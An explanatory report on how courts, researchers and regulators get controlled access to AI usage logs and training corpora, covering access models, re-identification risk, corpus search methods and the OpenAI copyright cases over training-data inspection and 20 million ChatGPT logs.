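# Secure access for outsiders to AI usage logs and training data

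## What outsiders ask to inspect and how access is controlled

AI companies keep two kinds of record that outsiders want to examine. A usage log stores people's exchanges with a deployed AI system, along with details such as the time and the account. A training corpus is the text, images or other data a company used to train a model. Publishing either one in full would expose private lives, other people's copyrighted work, or both. Courts, universities, auditors and governments have therefore looked for ways to let outsiders learn from the records without publishing them, and have borrowed much from older systems for health and tax records. The data holder is the company or agency that keeps the records. A reviewer is any outsider who inspects them, whether a litigant's expert, a researcher, an auditor or a regulator.

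### What the records look like

A good public picture of a usage log comes from WildChat, a dataset that researchers built by offering people free use of ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect their chats. According to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), the fields for each conversation include the model, the time, the number of turns, the language, the results of automatic moderation, the country and state, and a hashed IP address (the user's network address after a scrambling that always turns the same address into the same code). A company's own log would normally have an account number too. An invented record along those lines:

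> Account 7F3A had a six-turn conversation in English, logged at 21:14 on 4 March 2026 in Scotland, United Kingdom. Moderation raised no flags. The user pastes in a letter applying to be head of the only secondary school on an island and asks for a warmer tone. The system returns a new draft, and the user asks twice more for changes to the second paragraph.

Records in a training corpus are duller to read. The *FineWeb Datasheet* describes a large collection of English web pages that the AI company Hugging Face prepared for training language models. Each record holds the text of a page, an identifier, the web address, the date of collection, a score for how confidently software recognised the language, and a count of tokens, the word fragments that models process. So, again invented:

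> The text is "We missed the ferry, so Morag at the harbour café let us wait inside with the dog." It was collected from a travel blog on 15 October 2023. It is labelled as English with a score of 0.97 and is 21 tokens long.

No field identifies who wrote the sentence or who owns it, and Morag does not know she is in the data. Hugging Face masks email addresses and public IP addresses, but that would not help her. The real sample record in the datasheet identifies a chef by first name and workplace.

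Training corpora can contain private information, as usage logs do, even when they are collected from the open web. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool, a public training set of 12.8 billion captioned images, and found credit card and passport numbers in it. They estimate that at least 136,000 of the images show people's résumés, and that the curators' face-blurring tool missed at least 100 million real faces.

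The size of a dataset also limits how it can be inspected. The document counts in *Common Corpus* (2025), a collection of openly licensed material, add up to about 517 million, which is too many for anyone to read. Reviewers have to search or sample the documents, and what they find depends on how they do it.

### Who asks, and which records would answer

A newspaper publisher suing an AI company might want to know whether the chatbot has been giving users passages from the newspaper's articles, which only the usage logs can show. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* describes chatbot outputs as possible key evidence of infringement for this reason. If the publisher also claims that the company copied the articles to train the model, it needs the training corpus, because even complete logs would not help much with that claim.

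Researchers also need logs to check whether the chatbot's health advice is safe, and one research team obtained some without going through the company. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), 1,252 people in four countries exported their own ChatGPT histories and donated 202,590 conversations. Before they donated, a script on their own machines removed names and email addresses. This method reaches only people willing to donate.

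An auditor usually starts from a claim the company has made about itself, for example that its safeguards stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. The auditor can test this claim with prompts, but needs usage logs and the attached moderation decisions to see how the safeguards behave in ordinary use.

A regulator might want to know what data a model was trained on and whether it included personal or copyrighted material. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB2013 has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). A regulator would need access to the training data itself to check that the summary is accurate.

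### Why data holders resist

User privacy is the objection companies raise most loudly to sharing logs. When the New York Times sought 20 million ChatGPT conversations as evidence, OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) pointed out that people share some of the most personal parts of their lives with the system. Bloomberg Government reported a reply from Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, who said that a company that really cared about privacy would not be collecting all this data. That is a fair criticism of the company, but it does not protect the users, whose conversations have already been collected.

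Copyright mostly concerns the training corpus. It contains works owned by thousands of other people, and giving a reviewer a copy means copying those works again. The curators of CommonPool distribute a table of captions and web addresses and leave each user to download the images. Hong and colleagues note that the licence covers the table but not the images. A company facing copyright claims is also reluctant to show anyone a file that might prove them.

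Trade secrets are another concern. The AI company xAI sued California over AB2013, arguing that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reported that a judge refused to halt the law in March 2026. That case concerned a published summary, but the argument is stronger against showing outsiders the corpus itself, because they could copy a choice of sources and filters that took a company years to develop.

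In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) worry that someone who learns enough about a company's data and training methods could rebuild a similar model, and they put full training data in the deepest of three levels of access. They concede that some of the threats they list are hypothetical, and Google supported the project, so the list is not a reliable measure of how often these threats occur.

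These reasons have some merit, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers under controlled terms. The remaining disagreement is about what the terms should be.

### Five forms of access

The arrangements in use come down to five forms, starting with the one that shows the reviewer most.

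1. A de-identified copy. The data holder removes or masks names and other details that point to a person, then hands over the file. The reviewer can search it, keep it and combine it with anything else. The data holder cannot take it back.
2. A supervised review machine. The data holder sets up a computer with no connection to other networks, and reviewers come and inspect the records on it under agreed rules, for example about what notes they may take away.
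3. A remote research environment, usually under the name trusted research environment. Approved researchers log in from elsewhere and analyse records that never leave the system. Staff inspect the results for disclosure risk before release, a step known as output checking. The Secure Lab in UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework* is one example.
4. The reviewer's code, run by the data holder. The reviewer writes the analysis and gets back the results without reading a single record.
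5. Summary results only. The data holder does its own analysis and passes on counts, percentages or charts, sometimes with random noise added under a mathematical limit called differential privacy.

Clean rooms and secure enclaves are technical ways to provide the last two forms. A clean room combines two parties' data and releases only approved summaries, and a secure enclave hides data from the machine's operator.

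This order is rough. A reviewer at a supervised machine may read raw text that would be masked in a de-identified copy. But someone with the copy can look at all of it for as long as they like and compare it with any other source. Similarly, according to the Five Safes framework's website, the data in research environments can be highly detailed because so much else is controlled.

### Where the idea of structured access came from

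Structured access means letting outsiders use or study something through controlled channels instead of giving them a copy. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) originally applied the phrase to preventing misuse of AI systems, rather than to access to logs or training data. Its main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI let approved customers use over the internet while keeping the model on its own servers. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

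Shevlane distinguished structured access from an earlier idea, structured transparency. The usual example of structured transparency is a sniffer dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is inside. He thought selective disclosure worked well for facts, such as medical data, but badly for software, because a person who knows enough to use a program for good also knows enough to use it for harm. By that reasoning, inspecting logs and training data is closer to structured transparency than to using a model such as GPT-3, though "structured access" is the name that stuck.

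*Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a post from the research institute GovAI, suggested special logins that would give researchers deeper access than customers get. Bucknall and Trager (2023) then focused entirely on outside research in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They reviewed published papers and interviewed AI researchers to find the minimum access that different kinds of work require. They sorted access into five categories: sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and a "meta" category that includes inspecting training data. The scheme understandably leaves out usage logs, since it was meant for people who study models rather than how people use them. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues wrote that there was still no common framework for describing how much access an evaluator gets.

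### The Five Safes, applied to a request for chat logs

People who look after statistical and medical data have had a checklist for access decisions since 2003. The data lab at Statistics New Zealand named it the Five Safes. It splits each decision into five parts: projects, people, data, settings and outputs. The checklist could apply, for example, when a university team asks an AI company for 50,000 conversations in which users mention a medicine.

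The "safe projects" test is whether the use is lawful, ethical and sensible. A study of dangerous dosage advice should pass, but a drug maker's plan to learn what patients say about a rival probably should not, even if both would use the same data. The "safe people" test is whether the company can trust the team, which depends on the team's training, signed undertakings and a university that would answer for a breach.

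The request has trouble meeting the safe data requirement, which concerns how far the records themselves could reveal someone. UK LLC's *The Five Safes Framework* sets out the rules of a British environment for health and population research. They exclude names, dates of birth, locations smaller than a region of England or a UK nation, and free-text fields that could include personal details. Because a chat log is nearly all free text, the team would receive timestamps and turn counts under that last rule but could learn nothing about dosage.

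Safe settings concerns whether the place of work limits misuse and mistakes, which a locked machine does better than a researcher's laptop. Safe outputs concerns whether the results identify anyone. A table reporting 412 conversations about ibuprofen is harmless, but a row with two conversations about a drug for a very rare disease breaks any sensible minimum group size, the rule that no result may describe fewer than a set number of people. Quotations are also a problem, because the vivid passages that researchers most want to print may be recognisable to the people who wrote them and to their families.

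The request does not have to score well on each of the Five Safes, because what counts, according to the Five Safes site, is the combination. Nobody can make the chat text safe without ruining it for this study, so the other four controls have to provide the protection. That is a fairly strong argument against sending the team a copy.

### How a person survives the removal of names

The island letter from earlier contained no name. Here it is with two more invented records from the same account.

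| Account | Time | What the user asks |
|---|---|---|
| 7F3A | 4 March, 21:14 | To improve a letter applying for the headship of the only secondary school on an island |
| 7F3A | 19 March, 06:40 | For a weekly plan for a mother of twins whose husband works on the ferry |
| 7F3A | 2 April, 23:55 | Whether she must tell a new employer that she takes lithium |

The first record narrows the possibilities to a few applicants. Anyone who lives on the island could name her with the second record, and a stranger could probably do so using the school's website and a local newspaper. The third record alone could have come from any of thousands of people, but the account code makes it dangerous by linking it to the other two. Re-identification means working out whom a de-identified record describes. The basic method is to use a shared detail to link a record that identifies someone to another that contains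 something private about them.

Deleting the code would break the chain, but a researcher could no longer follow how one person's use changes over months, and an auditor could no longer spot a user who splits a harmful request across ten sessions. Conversations can also be linked without the code. *WildChat* (2024) warns that hashed IP addresses and browser details could let researchers link conversations from the same user. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) did this to study habits, without trying to name anyone. After addresses that looked shared were removed, 2,522,330 conversations remained from 1,830,631 hashed addresses, or about 1.4 each, and the paper treats results for individual users with caution. So few conversations would reveal little about a person. The donated ChatGPT histories average about 162 conversations a person, and a company's log organised by account would look much more like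 those.

### Two tests for every arrangement

One test is re-identification risk, which is whether someone could work out who a person is from what the reviewer sees or publishes. The other is audit completeness, which is how fully an inspection covers the records relevant to its question. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the difficulty an auditor has in confirming that a company has left out nothing material.

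Protecting against the first danger often makes the second worse. The version of WildChat used in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* leaves out conversations that software flagged as toxic. This is a reasonable precaution for a public file, but anyone who used the file to measure abuse of chatbots would find far too little. Similarly, a minimum group size protects people with unusual characteristics but also hides rare events.

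Sometimes a reviewer can get better evidence without exposing more users. An auditor who draws 10,000 conversations at random from the full log exposes roughly as many users as one who reads 10,000 picked by the company, but the random sample is far harder to rig. Brundage and colleagues recommend random sampling of logs, and say auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Running the reviewer's code over the whole log goes further, covering every conversation without showing the reviewer any of them. But the code finds only what its author thought to look for, and a reviewer who reads no conversations has few chances to notice anything unexpected.

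## Training data on a locked computer: the OpenAI copyright cases

Several groups of authors sued OpenAI in 2023 and needed to see its training data to prove that the company had copied their books. On 24 September 2024, authors including Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Paul Tremblay told a federal court in California that they had agreed with OpenAI on how to inspect the data. *OpenAI Training Data to Be Inspected in Authors' Copyright Cases* (Currier, 2024) quotes a Hollywood Reporter story calling this the first time OpenAI would open the data for review.

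According to Futurism's summary of the terms, OpenAI would put the data on a computer with no connection to the internet or any shared network, in a secure room at its San Francisco headquarters. Visitors would have to show identification, give their names for a log, sign a non-disclosure agreement and leave phones and other electronics outside. They might be able to take notes, but could not copy the data. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reported that a magistrate judge then adopted the protocol.

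OpenAI's choice of pages can be a trade secret, although Futurism thought the ban on copying was absurd because the public had created the material.

### Rules borrowed from patent cases

The locked room comes from patent litigation. An inventor who accuses a software company of using a patented method has to read the company's source code to prove it, and the company does not want a competitor to obtain that code. The usual compromise is a stand-alone computer in a locked room, where outside lawyers and experts read the code and may ask for printouts of short passages for court papers. The federal court for northern California publishes a model protective order for patent cases, a court order limiting who may see evidence and what they may do with it, with terms like these. Lawyers for the New York Times, which sued OpenAI in December 2023, also used a closed room for its original purpose,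 to read the company's code, according to a Business Insider story quoted in Currier (2024), in *Why The New York Times' lawyers are inspecting OpenAI's code*.

The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data* (2025), a similar agreement between Anthropic and another group of authors, covers source code and training data in one set of rules. The review room is open from nine to five on business days, and reviewers give five business days' notice for visits after the first. Anthropic staff may watch from outside the room, but only to check that nobody is copying. Reviewers type notes on a separate computer and may write down which files they found, but not what the files contain. At the end of each day they take the notes away on a drive, and Anthropic's lawyers should not read them.

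To take away an extract, a reviewer saves it in a folder named "Print Request", with the file name, path and line numbers. Anthropic has five business days to hand it over or object, and a judge settles any dispute that remains.

Reviewers need search software to examine a training corpus, because they can't trace their way to the relevant part as a programmer can by following a program from one function to the next. Anthropic agreed to supply Python with four standard packages for handling tables, arithmetic, machine learning and language processing, none of which is a search engine for billions of documents. Reviewers could request other tools at their own expense with five days' notice, and Anthropic could object. Anthropic also promised a directory of the training data with brief descriptions.

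Reviewers in these rooms read unmasked text, so the privacy of the people named in it depends on the small number of visitors, their signatures and the ban on copying. The *Modified Stipulated Protective Order in Books cases* (2025) lets either side in the authors' cases against OpenAI mark extremely sensitive material "attorneys' eyes only", so clients may see even less than their lawyers. If the data carried that label, a novelist would have to rely on her lawyer's account of how her own book appeared in it.

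### The searches that disappeared

The New York Times and the other news publishers suing OpenAI also inspected training data in San Francisco. Their joint motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026) gives their account of what happened. At a hearing on 12 September 2024, OpenAI told the judge that it did "not currently have tools to search" the data efficiently, and that a search would take either side a very long time. It proposed a "sandbox", a single room with laptops where the publishers could search the data themselves. Neither of the publishers' main law firms had an office in the city, so lawyers and experts flew across the country.

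The publishers counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said OpenAI refused to install some of the software they had supplied in advance and shut down searches already running.

OpenAI had given the publishers two virtual machines, simulated computers that run as software on a larger one. The publishers told the judge in a letter that on 14 November 2024 OpenAI engineers had erased all the programs and search results on one of the machines. In the letter, quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*, they added that they had "no reason to believe" the erasure was intentional. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*, they had to redo weeks of work because the recovered data was too incomplete to trace how their articles had gone into the models.

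OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* blames the Times. According to OpenAI, the Times asked for a change to one machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the Times should not have been storing its searches. OpenAI maintains that no actual data was lost and that the Times only had to run the searches again.

Both sides agree that OpenAI made the change and that the publishers lost the organisation of their results. They disagree about who was at fault and how much the loss mattered. The publishers have a good case that it mattered a lot. A list of ten thousand matches is of little use if nobody can tell which article or data set each match belongs to, even if every match is still on the disk. Rerunning the searches is also a bigger job when it means more days in a locked room on the other side of the country.

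The accident showed that reviewers could lose work under this arrangement even if everyone acted in good faith. Their work was stored on a machine that the opposing party administered, and the rules against copying made it hard to keep a backup elsewhere.

The publishers then spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run for them. They still did not know everything that was on the machines. In May 2026, OpenAI told them that a set of ChatGPT conversations they had been requesting had been available on the training-data machine since April 2025. The publishers replied that OpenAI had either put the set there without realising or buried it. A good directory of the machine's contents would have quickly shown whether the conversations were there.

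### A full data set under a sealed protocol

The authors in California eventually obtained more than access to an inspection room. On 27 January 2025, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give their lawyers the complete English Colang data set, which it had used to train GPT-4. The law firm Debevoise describes the dispute in its briefing *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). OpenAI had already handed over two data sets, LibGen 1 and 2, that allegedly contained pirated books, but it offered only the English Colang documents of 20,000 words or more. The authors objected that this would miss some of the copying. OpenAI answered that producing everything would be burdensome and would expose the data on a less secure system.

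The judge sided with the authors on the data and partly with OpenAI on how to protect it. The data set's size and technical details stayed secret, and the two sides had to file a new security protocol under seal.

OpenAI's 20,000-word cut-off applies to each document, so it could exclude books even though most are longer than that. If someone had divided a 90,000-word novel into eighteen files of 5,000 words, the corpus would contain the complete novel, but the part that OpenAI offered would contain none of it. The cut-off would also exclude short stories and long extracts.

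The order let reviewers run long searches on their own equipment instead of in the locked room, without waiting for OpenAI to install anything. It also added a risk, because any names and private details in the data were now on a second system. The protocol is sealed, so the public cannot judge how well it protects them.

### How to look for a work in a corpus

These searches are large. The news publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), and each work could appear anywhere in the corpora. The methods are easier to follow with a single sentence, such as the invented one from the travel blog: "We missed the ferry, so Morag at the harbour café let us wait inside with the dog."

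The simplest method is exact matching, in which the computer looks for the same characters in the same order. The matches it finds are reliable, but it misses a passage if even one letter has changed. Most reviewers therefore convert everything to lower case and remove the punctuation before searching.

Hashing is a faster form of exact matching. A program turns each text into a short code, and identical texts always give identical codes, so the reviewer can compare lists of codes instead of the texts. This works well for finding a known file, such as a particular pirated copy of a novel, but it can't find an edited copy, because the edited copy's code will be completely different.

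Overlapping word sequences are less affected by edits. The reviewer lists every run of, say, five consecutive words in the work, such as "we missed the ferry so" and then "missed the ferry so Morag". A text of *n* words has *n* − 4 such runs, so this 17-word sentence has 13. Changing one word alters at most five of them.

| Version in the corpus | Exact match for the sentence? | Five-word runs that survive, out of 13 |
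|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Yes | 13 |
| "ferry" replaced by "boat" | No | 9 |
| "harbour" split in two by a line break | No | 8 |
| "ferry" replaced by "boat" and "café" garbled | No | 4 |
| "The boat had gone, but a kind woman took us and the dog in" | No | 0 |

The length of the run is a compromise, because a short run such as "at the end of the" appears on thousands of pages by chance, while a long run misses text with frequent small changes.

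A few matches do not prove that the training data contains the whole work. A 90,000-word novel has 89,996 runs of five consecutive words, and a book review that quotes one 200-word passage shares 196 of them, or about 0.2 per cent. Someone inspecting the data to show that a company copied the book should report what share of the book's runs turned up and where in the book they came from.

Near-duplicate search applies the same idea to whole documents. The original sentence and the "boat" version contain 17 distinct runs in total and share nine of them, so their similarity is 9/17, or about 53 per cent. Calculating this for every pair of documents in a large corpus would take far too long. In 1997 the computer scientist Andrei Broder published a shortcut, now known as MinHash. A program gives every run a scrambled number and keeps only the smallest number from each document. The chance that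 two documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity. If the program repeats this with 100 different scramblings, the two versions should have the same smallest number in about 53 of them. The program then compares 100 numbers per document, however long the document is.

This shortcut can miss a short work copied into a long document, which matters in copyright cases. If a 1,000-word page quotes the ferry sentence in full, the page contains all 13 of the sentence's runs, but they are only 13 of the page's 996. The similarity is 1.3 per cent, below any sensible threshold for a match. To find such copying, the reviewer has to measure the share of the work that appears in the document, not the similarity between the two.

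### What the company's own processing hides

A corpus has usually been through several rounds of processing before a reviewer sees it, and each round can cause a search to miss text that is there. Text taken from a PDF can contain stray line breaks and page numbers. Accented letters turn into nonsense when a program reads them with the wrong character set. Some companies store the final corpus as numbers that stand for tokens, which the reviewer must convert back to text before searching.

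Removing duplicates causes a subtler problem. Suppose a newspaper article appears on the newspaper's website and on twenty sites that copied it. The company's software keeps only one copy, which may well come from one of the twenty. If it does, a reviewer who searches for the newspaper's web address won't find the article, although its full text is in the data.

Filters can also hide copying. If a company downloads a book and later removes it for poor formatting, a search of the final corpus won't find it, even though the company copied it. To prove the copying, a reviewer needs earlier versions of the corpus, which are larger and which companies are more reluctant to produce. Debevoise reports that in a similar case against Meta, a court gave authors access to the data sets used for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adapts a model to particular tasks. But the judge considered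 the raw data so large that making Meta produce it would be too burdensome.

If a company has deleted a data set, no search can recover it, and the reviewer has to rely on download records, code that mentions the missing files, and employees' memories. A search that finds nothing is therefore only as reliable as the company's account of what it kept. In a footnote to their motion, the news publishers mentioned that the author plaintiffs planned a separate motion over OpenAI's alleged destruction of data related to books.

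### Did OpenAI already have the search tools?

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for concealing that it could search its training data. They pointed to Project Giraffe, OpenAI's internal work on regurgitation, which is when a model repeats passages from its training data. According to the publishers, OpenAI had built tools that found their articles in the training data so that it could stop ChatGPT from repeating them. They said the company then narrowed the resulting lists to the articles that the model was likely to reproduce. They also said OpenAI handed over results of such searches in June 2025, nine months after telling the judge that it had no efficient way to search.

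Ian Crosby, the Times's lead lawyer, said that OpenAI had lied to the public and the court (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026). In its formal reply in August, OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and said it had spent millions of dollars producing evidence (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It also argued that the publishers were treating routine behaviour in a heavily contested case as misconduct (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

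Much of the dispute is about what counts as a search tool. OpenAI had told the publishers in early 2025 that the Giraffe tool they identified did not do what they were asking for. That could be true, since a program that checks selected articles for the risk of regurgitation may not be able to find every copy of 10.8 million works. But the publishers would have welcomed even a partial list in September 2024, before anyone travelled to San Francisco. If the publishers' dates are right, OpenAI's statement at the hearing was at best incomplete. The public version of the motion redacts most of the testimony it relies on, so it is hard for an outsider to conclude more than that.

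The closest thing to a neutral finding came before the publishers' motion. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2026), in *Opinion & Order re: Monaco Deposition*, reviewed the January testimony of Vincent Monaco, the employee OpenAI had chosen to speak for it on Project Giraffe. He had prepared for two to five hours and talked only to lawyers. He could not tell the publishers whether their articles were in the project's filter, and he said "don't know" more than 40 times. OpenAI's lawyer objected more than 200 times. Wang found that Monaco was not adequately prepared and that the objections had obstructed the questioning. She postponed any decision on sanctions until he had testified again, and she did not find that OpenAI had hidden its tools. The publishers based their motion on the second session, held the day after her order.

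No ruling on the sanctions motion had appeared by early November 2026. OpenAI's list of filings for the year, which runs to 30 October, includes none, although a company might leave out a decision that went against it. Rijo reported on 2 November that the judge had not yet decided the larger question of whether training on the articles was lawful.

### What outsiders find when the corpus is open

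Researchers can study an open corpus without negotiating a visit. The best-known discovery in one dates from December 2023, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He examined LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion image links and captions that developers had used to train image generators. He could not lawfully collect images of child abuse to look at them, so he used the list's safety scores to pick out likely links and sent those to PhotoDNA. This Microsoft service compares images with known abuse material using a hash that still matches after someone resizes or slightly alters a picture.

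Thiel identified more than 3,200 suspected images, and outside checks confirmed about 1,000. The true number was probably higher, since many links had stopped working and PhotoDNA recognises only material that someone has already reported. LAION, the organisation behind the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in 2024. Hong and colleagues' audit of the CommonPool images also depended on open access to the data.

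Newer tools make such searches much quicker for text. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which shows passages in a response from one of the institute's OLMo models that appear word for word in the training data. The institute publishes that data, which contains about 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace uses an index that lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find a phrase, the program checks the middle of the list, works out which half the phrase would be in, and repeats the process on that half. About 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion positions, so a user gets results within seconds.

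Because OLMoTrace relies on exact matching, it misses paraphrases. Its creators also warn that a match does not show that the model learned the phrase from that document. Still, anyone can repeat a search and check the result, which nobody outside the case can do with what the publishers found in San Francisco. Litigation is also far more expensive. O'Brien and Noveck put the Times's spending on its lawsuits against AI companies at more than $28 million.

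Public access gives the people in the data less privacy. A lawyer who came across Morag in the locked room would have signed an agreement not to talk about her. If the same text were in a public index, anyone could find the page in seconds by searching for her name and "harbour café".

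## Twenty million ChatGPT conversations in the New York Times lawsuit

The New York Times and the other news publishers complain that ChatGPT was trained on their articles and that it repeats or closely summarises those articles for its users. To prove the second claim, they needed usage logs. They asked for the logs in May 2024 but did not get a set they could search successfully until January 2026.

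Two judges dealt with the request. Magistrate Judge Wang oversees the exchange of evidence, and District Judge Sidney Stein presides over the case and hears objections to her orders.

### The order to keep every chat

OpenAI can't easily search its old conversations. In an objection filed on 24 November 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that it compresses conversations before moving them to long-term storage, where only a few details, such as the date, stay searchable. It would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every one that mentions the New York Times. Newer conversations are easier to search because, according to the News Plaintiffs, as the publishers call themselves in court, OpenAI keeps logs in searchable tables for 30 days before it compresses or deletes them.

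The publishers wanted OpenAI to search each month's logs for their articles before deleting them. OpenAI replied in January 2025 that it had no existing way to pick out conversations containing the articles. On 13 May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ...". The order covered even chats that users had chosen to delete.

The order ended in October 2025, which OpenAI says restored users' control over their private chats. For about five months, people who deleted chats could not count on them being erased, though the order did not give outsiders access to anyone's chats. If OpenAI could have searched its recent logs, as the publishers now allege, a much narrower order would have been enough.

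### From 1.4 billion chats to 20 million

In May 2025 the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered up to 20 million in June, and in July the publishers asked the court for 120 million. In August they accepted OpenAI's number but reserved the right to ask for more. They chose nearly 20 million conversations using a list of basic details that OpenAI had supplied.

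Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) described the twenty million conversations as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded business and education accounts and the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. Anything the experts found in these logs therefore applies only to the consumer chatbot.

The two sides then disputed the terms of their agreement. The publishers expected to receive all 20 million chats, but OpenAI said it had offered a pool to search and would hand over only the relevant chats. On 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported three days later. On 3 December she refused to reconsider, and the next day she told OpenAI to give the same logs to the authors who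 are suing over their books.

Wang found it suspicious that OpenAI had paid to de-identify all 20 million chats if it never meant to produce them. In an appeal brief of 10 December, OpenAI (2025) answered that it always de-identifies conversations before analysing their content, even when nobody will read them. This sensible practice makes the de-identification weak evidence of OpenAI's intentions. But National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) also describes the October offer to search the sample as a change of position.

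The two sides also argued over a precedent, a lawsuit by music publishers in which Anthropic had produced five million pairs of prompts and answers without filtering them for relevance. In May 2025, when the sides were discussing how large a sample should be, OpenAI's lawyer called that case the "most pertinent and relevant" one. By November OpenAI considered it no guide, because Anthropic had volunteered the data and the judge never had to decide whether to force it to do so. OpenAI was right about that, but its lawyer's earlier statement did not help its argument.

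Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. Under federal rules, he could overturn them only if they were clearly mistaken or contrary to law, and ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him as finding that they were neither. He might have struck a different balance if he had decided the matter first.

### Were 99.99 per cent of the chats irrelevant?

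OpenAI argued that more than 99.99 per cent of the sample had nothing to do with the publishers' claims. It based this figure on an estimate by the publishers and their expert, made when the publishers asked for 120 million chats, that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent would contain relevant output. At that rate, a sample of 20 million would include between 200 and 1,200 relevant chats.

In a letter of 12 November 2025, the News Plaintiffs (2025) denied having conceded anything about the rest. They read OpenAI's own research as suggesting that 14 to 24 per cent of users look for information about people, current events, products and recipes, as newspaper readers do. OpenAI (2025) replied two days later that asking ChatGPT how to poach an egg does not make a conversation relevant to the lawsuit.

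OpenAI is clearly right that the egg conversation doesn't help show whether ChatGPT copied an article. But OpenAI's defence is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts applying it consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. The egg conversation might matter a little to the market effect, because someone who gets a recipe from ChatGPT may not open a newspaper's cookery pages.

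Wang ruled that the whole sample was relevant, and Stein agreed. Chats containing copied articles were relevant to the publishers' claims, and the others were relevant to OpenAI's defence because they show what else people do with ChatGPT.

OpenAI's later conduct supports the judges. In its September 2026 request for judgment without a trial, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI relied on how few chats in the sample contained copied text. That argument depends on the total of 20 million as much as on the number with copied text. OpenAI could fairly object that the publishers did not have to read the other chats to count them, but the publishers did need some way to check that the count of chats with copied text was complete.

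### Would searches have been enough?

OpenAI proposed instead to find chats connected with the publishers' work by searching for keywords and overlapping word sequences, as reviewers do in training data, and to hand over the matches. For the other chats, it would supply labels from classifiers, programs that sort conversations by type, so that the publishers could study how people use ChatGPT without reading what they wrote. Wang had told the parties in May 2025 to use classifiers for the API logs.

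This would have protected far more people, because by the publishers' own estimate their lawyers would have received at most about 1,200 chats. OpenAI also had a precedent in *Nichols v. Noom*, a 2021 case about a weight-loss company, in which a judge in the same court refused to order the disclosure of unfiltered chat logs and told the parties to use search terms. Wang thought that case was different because the remaining chats in this one were relevant to fair use.

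The proposal was weaker as a way of finding evidence. Word searches find copied wording, but the publishers also complain about close summaries, which may not share even five consecutive words with the article, as happened with the reworded ferry story. National Law Review also pointed out that if one party controls the search tools and the index, the other may be unable to confirm that the results are complete or to test a different idea.

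The publishers also objected that choosing search terms together would reveal their lawyers' thinking. OpenAI replied that both sides had shared search terms throughout the case without complaining, which seems a good answer.

As a compromise, OpenAI could have handed over the matches along with a small random selection of the other chats, to check whether the searches had missed anything. This check would have been weak because relevant chats are so rare. Even if the searches had missed every relevant chat, a selection of 100,000 would contain only one to six of them on average. That is a fairly good reason to let the publishers search the whole sample themselves, though not to let them read it freely.

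OpenAI also argued that Wang should have chosen its proposal because it was less intrusive. Stein answered that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to order the least burdensome form of disclosure.

### The three safeguards

Wang accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy. She decided that a smaller sample, de-identification and the protective order already in force were enough to protect it.

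The smaller sample protected privacy more than OpenAI admitted. OpenAI holds tens of billions of conversations, so the sample contains no more than about one in 500. Random sampling also splits up people's chat histories. It would probably have included at most one of the three chats from the invented island teacher, and a reviewer would have had no other chat to link it to. OpenAI called the reduction "cold comfort" to the people whose chats are in the sample, which is correct for anyone whom a single conversation can identify.

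De-identification, at least as OpenAI first planned it, was the weakest of the three. The process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers. OpenAI submitted two sworn statements saying that the process is not designed to remove private information that does not directly identify anyone, such as medical details, finances or confidential source code. It would have left the teacher's question about lithium unchanged. OpenAI also cited the search logs that AOL published in 2006, which two Times reporters used to identify one of the users.

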